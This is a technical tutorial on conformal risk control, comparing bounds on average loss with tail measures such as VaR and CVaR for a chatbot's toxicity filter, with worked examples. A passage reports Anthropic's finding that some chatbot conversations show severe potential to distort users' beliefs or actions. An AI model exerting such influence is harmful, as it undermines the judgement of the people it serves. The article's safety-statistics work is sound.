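# Conformal Control of Tail Risk for Rare Catastrophic Failures, Compared with Control of Average Loss

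## The problem, the running example and the basic terms

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting the operating threshold of an automated system, such as a tumour detector or a content filter, so that the harm from its errors stays below a limit the operator chooses in advance. It uses labelled cases that were not used to train the system, and it does not require knowledge of the system's inner workings. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for the average harm per case. The average can be misleading when nearly all cases are harmless and a handful cause the damage, so newer methods instead bound the tail of the distribution of harm, meaning the worst few per cent of cases.

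### A chatbot with a filter

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and worries about toxic replies. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) works out this case in detail. For each prompt, the chatbot drafts several replies. A scoring model, such as Detoxify, gives each draft a machine score for toxicity, and a filter passes only the drafts that score below a threshold λ. The chatbot may send any draft that passes. If none does, it declines to answer.

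The company uses the machine score to decide what passes, but it cares about harm as human raters judge it, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). The score and the ratings can differ. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research, so the score alone isn't enough to choose the right cut-off. Human ratings are costly, and no one can rate a reply while the user waits for it. The company therefore collects ratings once, on a sample of prompts, and uses them to pick λ.

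For a given prompt and λ, the loss is the worst human rating among the drafts that pass, or 0 if none passes. Suppose a prompt yields three drafts with machine scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and human ratings of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. At λ = 0.3, only the first draft passes, and the loss is 0.1. At λ = 0.6, the second also passes, and the loss rises to 0.6. At λ = 0.9, all three pass, and the loss stays at 0.6 because the third draft's human rating is only 0.3. Taking the worst rating ensures that the loss never falls as λ rises, however badly the machine scores rank the drafts. Risk-control methods depend heavily on this property.

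At the lowest λ, no draft passes, so the loss is 0 for every prompt but the chatbot is useless. The company wants the largest λ that still keeps harm within its limit. If the scoring model is poor, λ must be much lower to keep harmful drafts out, and this also blocks many harmless ones. The guarantee still holds, because the result of Chen and colleagues puts no condition on how well machine and human ratings agree.

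### Why rare failures matter at scale

Even a low failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 100,000 failures over a billion queries. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or a billion in less than ten hours.

Tests before release can easily miss failures this rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions. If a model fails on 1 query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 independent queries has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. The same arithmetic applies to the company's sample of rated prompts.

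Rates of this order do occur. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported on about 1.5 million conversations from a single week. An automated classifier looked for severe "disempowerment potential", where the chatbot's influence on someone's beliefs, values or actions is so large that it compromises their judgement. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Harm was more likely in these conversations, but it was not confirmed. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70, and most conversations showed nothing of note. An average is least informative for losses distributed this way, with most near zero and a few that are serious.

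OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, again 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be about 250,000. The figure counts delicate situations, and the chatbot may handle most of them well. OpenAI also warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported rate substantially. The labels are noisy too, since clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues allow for this by treating the human rating as partly random and including that randomness in the loss distribution.

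### Loss, risk and the assumptions about data

A *loss* is a number from 0 to some maximum B that measures how bad one outcome is. In the chatbot example, B is 1. The *threshold* λ is the adjustable setting, and a larger λ lets more through. In the 2022 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a larger λ lets less through, so its formulas look reversed. The *calibration data* are n labelled cases, kept out of training, that the operator uses to choose λ. In the example, they are the prompts with human ratings.

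A *risk measure* summarizes the whole distribution of losses as one number, and the *target* α is the level that number must stay below. The most familiar risk measure is the average loss. The usual measures of the tail are value-at-risk (VaR), a high quantile of the loss, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen share of worst cases. The choice of measure can matter because distributions with the same average loss can have very different tails. If every reply has a loss of 0.01, the average loss and the CVaR over the worst 1% are both 0.01. If 99 replies in 100 have a loss of 0 and the other has a loss of 1, the average is still 0.01, but the CVaR over the worst 1% is 1.

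The obvious way to calibrate is to try values of λ on the rated prompts and keep the largest one whose measured risk does not exceed α. Because measured risk is only an estimate, the λ chosen on one sample may allow too much risk on the next. Risk-control methods differ largely in how they correct for this.

They also need some link between the calibration cases and future cases. Cases are *exchangeable* if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) if each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. A sequence is *stationary* if shifting it in time leaves its joint distribution unchanged.

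*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) identifies exchangeability as the fundamental requirement of conformal prediction, the older technique from which conformal risk control developed. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than being i.i.d. For example, prompts that a company draws at random from a fixed log, without replacement, are exchangeable but not independent. Stationary data may not be exchangeable. If abusive prompts arrive in bursts, their order carries information even when the pattern of bursts stays the same for years.

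### What to bound, and what kind of guarantee

An operator has to choose separately which feature of the loss distribution to bound and what kind of guarantee to accept. The phrase "conformal versus classical" conflates these two choices. Work on tail risk often contrasts its methods with "classical" ones. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, contrast their conformal procedure with classical ones that "rely on stationarity or linearity of expectation", but the methods they fault for depending on linearity include Adaptive Conformal Inference and Conformal Decision Theory, which are also conformal.

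Conformal prediction and the original conformal risk control both bound an expectation, or average, and methods for controlling the tail came later. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible answers and limits the probability that the true answer falls outside the set. If a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a hit as 0, that probability is the average loss. Conformal risk control extends the idea to any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises.

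*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, still controls average loss. It uses conformal risk control to decide which actions an agent may take on its own. With α set to 0.01, on average at most 1% of the agent's proposed actions are both harmful and carried out. This limits how often harm occurs, but it still allows up to 10,000 harmful actions per million proposed, on average. Because the loss is binary, a trivial mishap counts the same as a ruinous one.

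A *marginal* guarantee holds on average over the draw of the calibration data and of the next case. The company, however, calibrates only once and then uses the resulting filter. Suppose its target is an average loss of 0.05, and that of 100 equally likely calibration sets, 80 would produce a filter with an average loss of 0.02 and 20 would produce one with an average loss of 0.17. The overall average is 0.05, so the marginal guarantee holds, but the company has a one-in-five chance of getting a filter whose average loss is more than three times the target.

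A *high-confidence* guarantee applies to the filter that the company actually deploys. For at least a share 1 − δ of possible calibration sets, the resulting filter's risk is no higher than α. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give δ = 0.1 as a representative value in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. The filters just described would not qualify at that value, because only 80 sets in 100 meet the target. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) offers both kinds of control for the threshold of a language-model monitor. It calls the high-probability kind stronger, but notes that it gives a more conservative threshold and typically needs more calibration data. The high-probability kind is not stronger in every respect, because it does not limit the risk for the remaining tenth of sets. If 90 sets in 100 gave a risk of 0.05 and the other ten gave a risk of 1, the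 guarantee would hold, but the average risk over all sets would be 0.145.

A *long-run* guarantee covers a system's total losses over many rounds of deployment, while λ changes in response to them. The 2026 method of Chen and colleagues keeps the CVaR of the losses over T rounds below α plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The guarantee needs no assumption about where the data come from, and it holds even against an adversary who sees each λ before choosing the loss. But it gives no assurance about the next reply, or even the next week, and somebody has to keep measuring losses after launch.

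### How the methods developed

Conformal prediction dates from the late 1990s, in work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others. The name comes from scoring how poorly a new case conforms to earlier ones. In 2021, Bates and colleagues moved to general losses with risk-controlling prediction sets. Their high-confidence guarantee comes from tolerance regions, a statistical idea from the 1940s, and their proofs differ entirely from conformal ones. Conformal risk control followed in 2022 and extended the conformal argument to general losses. Its inventors also sketched an extension to quantiles and left CVaR as an open question. Later that year, *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounded quantiles of the loss and measures built from them. In February 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced conformal tail risk control, which has tighter bounds but a theorem that holds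 only in the limit of large n. In October 2025, *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) addressed the open question about CVaR and controlled it without any confidence parameter. Online control of CVaR appeared in 2026, and in September of that year *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gave high-confidence bounds that are tight and valid for finite samples.

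The order of invention does not match the two choices very neatly:

| Work | Bounds | Guarantee | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues, 2021 | Average | High-confidence | i.i.d. |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022 | Average | Marginal | Exchangeable |
| Snell and colleagues, 2022 | Quantiles and measures built from them, including CVaR | High-confidence | i.i.d. |
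| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles | High-confidence, in the limit of large n | i.i.d. |
| Yeh and colleagues, 2025 | CVaR and related measures | Marginal | Exchangeable |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | CVaR of the realised losses | Long-run | None, apart from bounded losses |
| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Quantiles and measures built from them, including CVaR | High-confidence | i.i.d. |

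## Choosing what to bound: the average, a quantile or the worst cases

The company with the chatbot filter has to choose a risk measure before it can set a target. Which of two filters ranks higher can depend on whether the company uses the mean loss, VaR or CVaR.

### Three risk measures

The mean, E[L], is the average loss over all cases. Every case has the same weight, so a thousand losses of 0.001 count as much as one loss of 1.

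The value-at-risk (VaR) at tail level β is the β-quantile of the loss L, the smallest number x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ β. At β = 0.99, the loss exceeds the VaR with probability at most 1%.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of cases. In terms of quantiles,

CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from β to 1.

Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) both come from finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced the name CVaR and gave 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the levels in common use. Other authors call CVaR expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. At level β = 0, CVaR equals the mean loss, and as β approaches 1 it approaches the largest possible loss. CVaR is never lower than the mean loss or the VaR at the same level.

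CVaR at level 0.99 is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. People often describe CVaR as the average of the losses above the VaR, which is correct when losses vary smoothly but fails when many cases share the same loss, as they do with human ratings. Suppose the loss is 1 for 0.5% of cases and 0.04 for the rest. Half of the worst 1% of cases then have a loss of 1 and half have a loss of 0.04, so the CVaR is 0.52. The VaR at the same level is 0.04. Averaging the losses above 0.04 gives 1, while averaging the losses at or above 0.04 includes every case and gives 0.0448. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, give the definition that handles such ties by counting only as many of the tied cases as are needed to fill the tail.

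### Two systems in opposite orders

System A loses 0.05 in every case. System B loses 1 in 1% of cases and 0.04 in the rest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.0496 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 |

An operator minimizing the mean or VaR would choose B, while one minimizing CVaR would choose A. Over a million prompts, A's losses total 50,000 and B's total 49,600. But about 10,000 of B's replies have the worst possible rating, and none of A's do.

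B does well on VaR because VaR depends only on where the tail begins. If B's rare loss were 0.05 instead of 1, its VaR at 0.99 would still be 0.04. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this a very serious shortcoming. VaR can also jump when β changes slightly. B's VaR is 0.04 at β = 0.99 and 1 at any higher level, whereas its CVaR rises gradually from 0.52 at β = 0.98 to 1 at β = 0.99.

The jump makes VaR hard to estimate from data. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quantity that equals 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, but any sound upper bound computed from samples is 2, however many samples there are. Similarly, a company testing B could not certify from samples that its VaR at 0.99 is 0.04.

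VaR can also hide a failure when an operator checks the parts of a system separately. Suppose each task passes through two independent components, and each has a 0.9% chance of causing a loss of 1 and otherwise causes none. Each component has a VaR of 0 at level 0.99. Together they cause a loss in about 1.8% of tasks, so the VaR of the combined loss is 1. The CVaR of a sum, however, never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs. Here each component has a CVaR of 0.9, and the combined loss has a CVaR of about 1.01, which is below their sum of 1.8.

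Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that VaR estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates, and that CVaR can perform poorly when the data describe the tail badly. For example, with 1,000 rated prompts and β = 0.99, CVaR averages only the ten worst cases. If a rater enters a 1 instead of a 0 by mistake, the mean rises by 0.001 and the CVaR can rise by as much as 0.1, while the VaR often barely changes.

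The choice would matter much less if losses were normally distributed. VaR and CVaR would then both equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 2.33 for VaR and 2.67 for CVaR at level 0.99), so they would rank systems with equal means identically. A chatbot filter's losses are far from normal because most are zero and a few are large.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

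Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids this step:

CVaR_β = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊]/(1 − β) }.

Here (L − t)₊ is the part of the loss above t, or 0 if the loss is below t.

One way to understand the formula is to treat t as money that the operator sets aside before each case. The operator pays t whatever happens, plus 1/(1 − β) times any loss beyond t, which is 100 times at β = 0.99. Raising t by a small amount ε costs ε and saves ε × P(L > t)/(1 − β) on average. The saving exceeds the cost as long as more than a share 1 − β of cases lose more than t. The expected cost is therefore lowest where that share falls to 1 − β, which is at the VaR. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst cases exceed the VaR, and adding t gives their average loss, the CVaR.

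For System B at β = 0.99, a reserve of 0 gives 0.0496/0.01 = 4.96. A reserve of 0.04 gives 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.96/0.01 = 1, and every reserve from 0.04 to 1 gives the same result. This minimum of 1 is the CVaR, and the lowest reserve t that attains it, 0.04, is the VaR. The 1999 paper proved the formula for loss distributions without jumps, and the 2002 paper extended it to distributions with jumps, such as System B's.

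A badly chosen t can make the expression larger than CVaR but never smaller. Once t is fixed, the expression is the average of a transformed loss, so a method that bounds averages can also bound CVaR. Yeh and colleagues base their procedure on this fact.

### Weighted averages of quantiles

The mean, VaR and CVaR all belong to one family. Each is a weighted average of the quantiles of the loss,

R_ψ = ∫ ψ(p) VaR_p dp, with p running from 0 to 1,

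where the weights ψ(p) are never negative and integrate to 1. For the mean, every quantile has weight 1. For VaR, all the weight sits on the quantile at β. For CVaR, quantiles above β have weight 1/(1 − β) and the others have none. Snell and colleagues add a fourth member, the VaR-interval, which spreads the weight evenly between two levels. They recommend it for operators who do not know exactly where to draw the line between outliers and the rest.

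A risk measure is *coherent* if it never falls when every loss rises, scales with the losses, shifts by the same constant as the losses, and never gives a combined loss more risk than the sum of the risks of its parts. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when the weights never decrease towards the worse cases. Measures with such weights are called *spectral* risk measures. They include the mean and CVaR but not VaR, because VaR's weight drops to zero beyond β.

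CVaR gives every case in the tail the same weight. Suppose System C loses 0.5 in 1% of cases and System D loses 1 in 0.5% of cases, and neither loses anything otherwise. Both have a mean loss of 0.005 and a CVaR of 0.5 at level 0.99. *Spectral Risk Measures with an Application to Futures Clearinghouse Variation Margin Requirements* (2011) objects that someone who uses CVaR is neutral between better and worse outcomes within the tail, which is inconsistent with risk aversion. Weights that increase with the severity of the loss can distinguish the two systems. For example, the average of the CVaRs at levels 0.99 and 0.995 is 0.5 for C and 0.75 for D.

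For non-negative losses, the same family has a second form that starts from probabilities:

R = ∫ g(P(L > x)) dx, with x running from 0 to B.

The function g distorts the probability of exceeding each loss x, which is why the measure is called a *distortion risk measure*. For the mean, g(u) = u. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) gives g(u) = min(u/(1 − β), 1) for CVaR. For VaR, g(u) is 0 up to u = 1 − β and 1 above it.

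### When a tail measure adds little

Suppose the only possible loss is a catastrophe with loss 1 that happens with probability p. Then P(L > x) equals p for every x from 0 up to but not including 1, and the formula above reduces to R = g(p). The mean is p, and for p up to 1 − β the CVaR is p/(1 − β), which is the mean multiplied by a constant. Keeping the CVaR at 0.99 below 0.1 is then the same as keeping the mean below 0.001, so a method that bounds the mean is enough. CVaR adds information only when losses are graded, so it adds none for CORA, the safeguard for phone agents, whose loss is binary.

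VaR is even less useful for such a catastrophe. It is 0 when p ≤ 1 − β and 1 otherwise, so at β = 0.99 it is 0 whether the failure rate is 1% or zero. But CVaR is positive whenever a loss is possible, as Pinelis (2013) proved for non-negative losses in *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles*.

A positive CVaR can still be small. The table gives the CVaR at several levels when 1 of 10,000 cases is a total failure and the rest are harmless. It also gives the highest rate of total failure that a CVaR target of 0.1 permits.

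| Tail level β | CVaR of a 1-in-10,000 failure | Highest failure rate under a target of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.002 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

At β = 0.95, the failure makes up only one part in 500 of the tail, so milder losses dilute it. If the rest of the worst 5% lose 0.3 each, the CVaR is 0.3014 with the catastrophe and 0.3 without it. A company that adopts the β of 0.95 or 0.99 used in finance would have a tail measure that barely changes with failures at the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for severe or delicate conversations. The company needs a β that matches the rarity of the failure it fears, although a higher β leaves fewer calibration cases in the tail.

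A bound on the mean also limits the tail. When losses are never negative, the worst 1 − β share of cases cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so

CVaR_β ≤ E[L]/(1 − β).

The same result follows from setting t = 0 in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Keeping the mean at or below 0.001 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 0.1 at level 0.99. For a yes/no catastrophe with p up to 1 − β, the inequality is an equality, so this limit on the mean is no stricter than the CVaR target. System A's CVaR of 0.05 already meets the target, but its mean is 50 times the 0.001 limit. To meet that limit, the operator would have to lower λ and block many harmless replies without improving the tail. Bounding CVaR directly therefore helps most where small routine losses occur alongside rare large ones.

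### The argument over mean and tail

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, ranks options by the probability-weighted average of how good or bad their outcomes are. On this view, a company that dislikes System B should keep the mean and change its loss scale. On the original scale, one reply of the worst kind counts as much as 20 replies with a loss of 0.05. If the company thinks it is as bad as 1,000 of them, it can keep the worst loss at 1 and lower the 0.05 to 0.001. B's ordinary loss of 0.04 then becomes 0.0008. A's mean is now 0.001 and B's is about 0.011, so A is better on the mean as well.

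Bounding the mean also limits total harm, which over a billion replies is very close to a billion times the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. Choosing the system with the lower CVaR can mean accepting much more total harm. For example, a system that loses 0.06 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise has a CVaR at 0.99 of 0.06, which is worse than System A's 0.05. Yet few people would choose A, because it does more than 80 times as much harm in total.

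Yeh and colleagues treat the mean and CVaR as two cases of one formula, the minimum over t of t + E[φ(L − t)], where the *disutility function* φ expresses how bad a loss of a given size is. Setting φ(x) = x gives the mean, and φ(x) = x₊/(1 − β) gives CVaR. CVaR is thus an expected disutility on a scale with a kink at t. Losses below t add nothing to the expectation, and the excess above t is multiplied by 1/(1 − β). Unlike in ordinary expected utility, the scale depends on the distribution of losses, because the kink moves with it, so how bad a given reply is depends on the system's other replies.

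Defenders of tail measures can reply that the argument for the mean requires a loss scale that nobody has. Chen and colleagues mention two common sources of scores. One is a dataset of 2 million online comments, each labeled for toxicity by up to ten people. Such ratings usually have a fixed maximum, and a vile insult and a credible incitement to murder may both receive it. The other is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and Chen and colleagues note that its scores capture only the order of preference. If scores give only an order, their mean has no clear meaning, and the company must decide for itself how much worse severe harm is than mild harm.

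This reply supports CVaR only in part. A does better than B on CVaR at 0.99 under any scale that keeps the ratings in the same order, while the comparison on the mean depends on the exchange rate. But CVaR averages numbers within the tail, so in general it also needs a meaningful scale there. Of the three measures, only VaR depends on order alone. No risk measure can distinguish between two harms that have received the same maximum score.

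Another counterargument is that a company, or the public, may tolerate many small harms and still refuse to let severe ones exceed a certain rate, whatever it gains elsewhere. Someone who receives one of B's worst replies isn't helped by the slightly milder replies that other people receive. A steeper loss scale would express the same refusal, as an expected-utility theorist can point out, but a company may find it easier to agree on a limit for the worst 1 in 1,000 cases than on a loss value for each kind of harm. CVaR is also the highest mean loss that reweighting the cases can produce if no case's weight grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − β), so bounding it offers some protection if the mix of prompts turns out worse than expected.

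*Spectral Risk Measures with an Application to Futures Clearinghouse Variation Margin Requirements* reports that VaR is consistent with expected utility only in a very unusual case, where the user ranks outcomes by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties.

The mean is the better default when a failure either happens or doesn't, or when the operator can honestly say how many mild harms equal a severe one. CVaR needs more data, but it is worth using when losses vary in severity, that ratio is disputed, and routine small losses would make up most of the average loss that a target on the mean allows.

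### Choosing the loss, the cap and β

The company should first decide what counts as one case. The mean and CVaR of the loss per reply depend only on the distribution of that loss, so neither changes if 100 severe failures arrive in one afternoon instead of over a year. If clustered failures do more harm than the same failures spread out, the case should be a conversation or a day's traffic. Calibration then needs many labelled conversations or days, not just many labelled replies.

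Raters need written anchor points for grades such as 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the numbers should reflect trades the company would accept. If it would not exchange one reply graded 1 for ten graded 0.1, the scale is wrong for the mean and probably for CVaR too. If the company cannot afford graded ratings and the labels record only "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", it should bound the mean and set the target directly as a failure rate.

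The cap B should equal the worst loss that can actually occur. Its size matters only relative to the mild losses and α, because multiplying every loss, B and α by the same constant also multiplies the mean and CVaR by that constant. If B is too low, disasters are recorded as the same loss as lesser harms. Raising B increases the amount of calibration data needed, because conformal risk control calibrates as if one additional case had lost the full B. With 999 calibration cases, that adds about 0.001 to the measured mean if B is 1, and about 0.1 if B is 100. Including severity in the loss scale, as expected-utility reasoning recommends, therefore requires more data. Yeh and colleagues reduce this requirement by letting the cap vary with λ. For example, if λ limits how much money an agent may spend on a task, the cap at each λ can be that spending limit.

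The company can choose β by working backwards from the highest rate of total failure it would tolerate. If the CVaR target α is below B, total failures can occur at a rate of at most α(1 − β)/B. With B = 1 and a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000, the company could use α = 0.002 at β = 0.95, α = 0.01 at β = 0.99 or α = 0.1 at β = 0.999. All three set the same limit on total failures but differ in how much mild harm they allow. At β = 0.95, the worst 5% of replies must average no more than 0.002, which rules out almost any routine rudeness. At β = 0.999, only the worst 1 in 1,000 must average no more than 0.1. The company should fix β before it looks at the calibration losses, since picking whichever level gives the most permissive filter would undermine the guarantee. This isn't necessary with the method of Snell and colleagues, because its bounds hold for all weightings of the quantiles at once.

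A company that cares about both routine harm and disasters can set one target for the mean loss and another for CVaR, calibrate a threshold for each, and deploy the smaller threshold. Because the loss never falls as λ rises, both bounds still hold at the smaller threshold.

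## Setting a threshold that bounds the average loss

Once the company has a loss scale and a target α for the average loss, it can use its rated prompts to choose λ. The measured average is an estimate, so conformal risk control corrects it by adding one imaginary case to the data.

### The calibration rule

The company first computes the loss L_i(λ) of each calibration prompt at each candidate λ. Once raters have scored every draft, the loss at any λ depends only on which drafts pass. At each λ, the company adds up the n losses, adds B for an imaginary prompt that goes as badly as possible, and divides by n + 1. It deploys the largest λ for which this padded average is at most α:

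λ̂ = max { λ : (L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α }.

If no λ qualifies, the company deploys the lowest one, at which no draft passes.

Suppose there are 999 rated prompts, B is 1 and the target is 0.01. The total calibration loss plus 1, divided by 1,000, must not exceed 0.01, so the total may be at most 9. The ratings might give these results:

| λ | Total calibration loss | Padded average | Qualifies |
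|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.0041 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.0074 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.0097 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.0106 | No |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 0.0152 | No |

The company deploys λ = 0.4. Without the imaginary prompt it would have chosen 0.5, where the plain average is about 0.0096.

Because the total never falls as λ rises, the company can search down from the highest λ and stop at the first one that qualifies, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes. On a continuous scale, a largest qualifying λ exists because the filter passes only drafts that score strictly below λ. If it also passed drafts scoring exactly λ, the loss could jump at the selected value.

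### Why the rule works

The threshold λ̂ guarantees that the expected loss on the next prompt, E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)], is at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by comparing λ̂ with λ′, the largest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 prompts, including the next one, is at most α. Nobody can compute λ′ in practice.

The next prompt's loss cannot exceed B, so the padded average is at least as high as the average over all n + 1 prompts. Any λ that passes the padded test therefore also passes the test on all n + 1 prompts, so λ̂ is at most λ′. Since the loss never falls as λ rises, the next prompt's loss at λ̂ is no higher than its loss at λ′.

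It remains to show that the expected loss at λ′ is at most α. λ′ depends on the n + 1 prompts but not on their order. Suppose we know the n + 1 prompts but not which one comes next. Exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be next, so the expected loss of the next prompt at λ′ is the average loss of all n + 1 prompts at λ′. That average is at most α by the definition of λ′.

This last step would not work for λ̂ itself, because λ̂ depends on which prompt is left out. The proof also requires a safe setting at which no loss exceeds α. The chatbot filter has one, since blocking every draft gives a loss of 0. The proof does not require independent prompts, a particular loss distribution or a good scoring model.

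### How close the average comes to the target

A rule that blocked every draft would also satisfy the guarantee, so it matters how close the expected loss comes to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are i.i.d., losses are never negative and a case's loss has zero probability of jumping at any given λ. With 999 prompts and a target of 0.01, the expected loss is then between 0.008 and 0.01.

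The shortfall has two causes. The calculation assigns the imaginary prompt the full loss B, while the real next prompt usually has a much smaller loss. Losses also rise in jumps, so a tiny increase in λ can add as much as B to the total, and the search may have to stop that far below the limit. Each effect adds at most B/(n + 1) to the shortfall. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses for which the shortfall comes arbitrarily close to 2B/(n + 1), so no smaller bound holds in general. If the scoring model rounds its scores to one decimal place, many losses jump together and the shortfall can be larger, although the upper bound α still holds.

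In 2022, the same researchers ran one of the method's first tests on PraNet, a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of polyp pixels the model missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of 0.1, measured the loss on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 across splits. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the loss was above 0.1 in about 45% of splits, though part of the variation across splits comes from measuring the loss on only 781 images.

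With few calibration cases, the unused allowance can be substantial. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, calibrated an image classifier on 50 cases with a target average loss of 15%, and standard conformal risk control reached only 14.21%. Their method calculates the allowance that the standard rule would leave unused on each possible sample of n + 1 cases and redistributes it among those cases. This raised the average loss to 14.95% and reduced the average size of the classifier's sets of possible labels from 10.77 to 8.92. The new rule is never more conservative than the standard one, but it requires knowing in advance which loss curves can occur.

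### What a marginal guarantee leaves to chance

When failures are rare, a marginal guarantee can hold despite large differences between calibration sets. Suppose the company lowers its target to 0.001, and raters record only whether a reply is harmful (1) or not (0). With 999 prompts, the total calibration loss plus 1 can be at most 1, so no calibration prompt may get a harmful reply. The company raises λ to the lowest machine score of any harmful draft in its data.

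Let λ* be the threshold at which the true failure rate is exactly 0.001, and suppose that machine scores vary continuously. Whenever none of the company's 999 prompts fails at λ*, the company sets its threshold above λ*, and the filter fails more often than the target allows. This happens with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. About 14% of calibration sets produce a filter that fails at more than twice the target rate, and about 5% produce one that fails at more than three times that rate. The marginal guarantee still holds, because the failure rate averaged over all calibration sets is 0.001.

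For a yes/no loss with continuous scores and i.i.d. cases, the distribution of the deployed failure rate is known. If k = α(n + 1) is a whole number, the rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) give the equivalent formula for prediction intervals in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution. The tail of the distribution shows how often an unfavourable calibration set occurs.

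The standard deviation is about α/√k, so the spread relative to the target is greatest when the target allows very few calibration failures. With a target of 0.01 and 999 prompts, k is 10, and about 46% of calibration sets still give a filter that exceeds the target. Only about 0.5% give one that exceeds twice the target, compared with 14% in the example above.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object to averaging over many calibration sets that nobody has observed. They sort the n observed losses, add B at the end, and give the n + 1 values random weights that sum to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely. The mean of the weighted sum is the padded average that conformal risk control uses, but Snell and Griffiths look at the sum's whole distribution. With no failures among 999 prompts, the mean is 0.001, and the weighted sum has a 90%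 chance of being below 0.0023. A company that wants 90% confidence therefore could not claim a failure rate of 0.001 from these data.

A marginal guarantee suits an operator that cares about the combined harm from many separately calibrated filters, for example one for each of 500 customers. Across many filters, good and bad calibration sets largely offset each other.

### High-confidence guarantees

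Bates and colleagues control the risk of the deployed filter by replacing the padded average with an upper confidence bound. For each λ, the company uses its data to compute a number U(λ), which is at least the true average loss for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. It deploys the largest λ for which U is below α at that λ and at every smaller one.

Monotonicity lets the company search over many values of λ without raising the probability of deploying a filter with too much risk above δ. Let λ* now be the point where the true average loss reaches α. To deploy a filter with too much risk, the company would have to choose a λ above λ*, which can happen only if U(λ*) is below α. Since α is the true average loss at λ*, this happens for at most a share δ of calibration sets.

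The bounds come from concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. The simplest version of Hoeffding's inequality gives

U(λ) = measured average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

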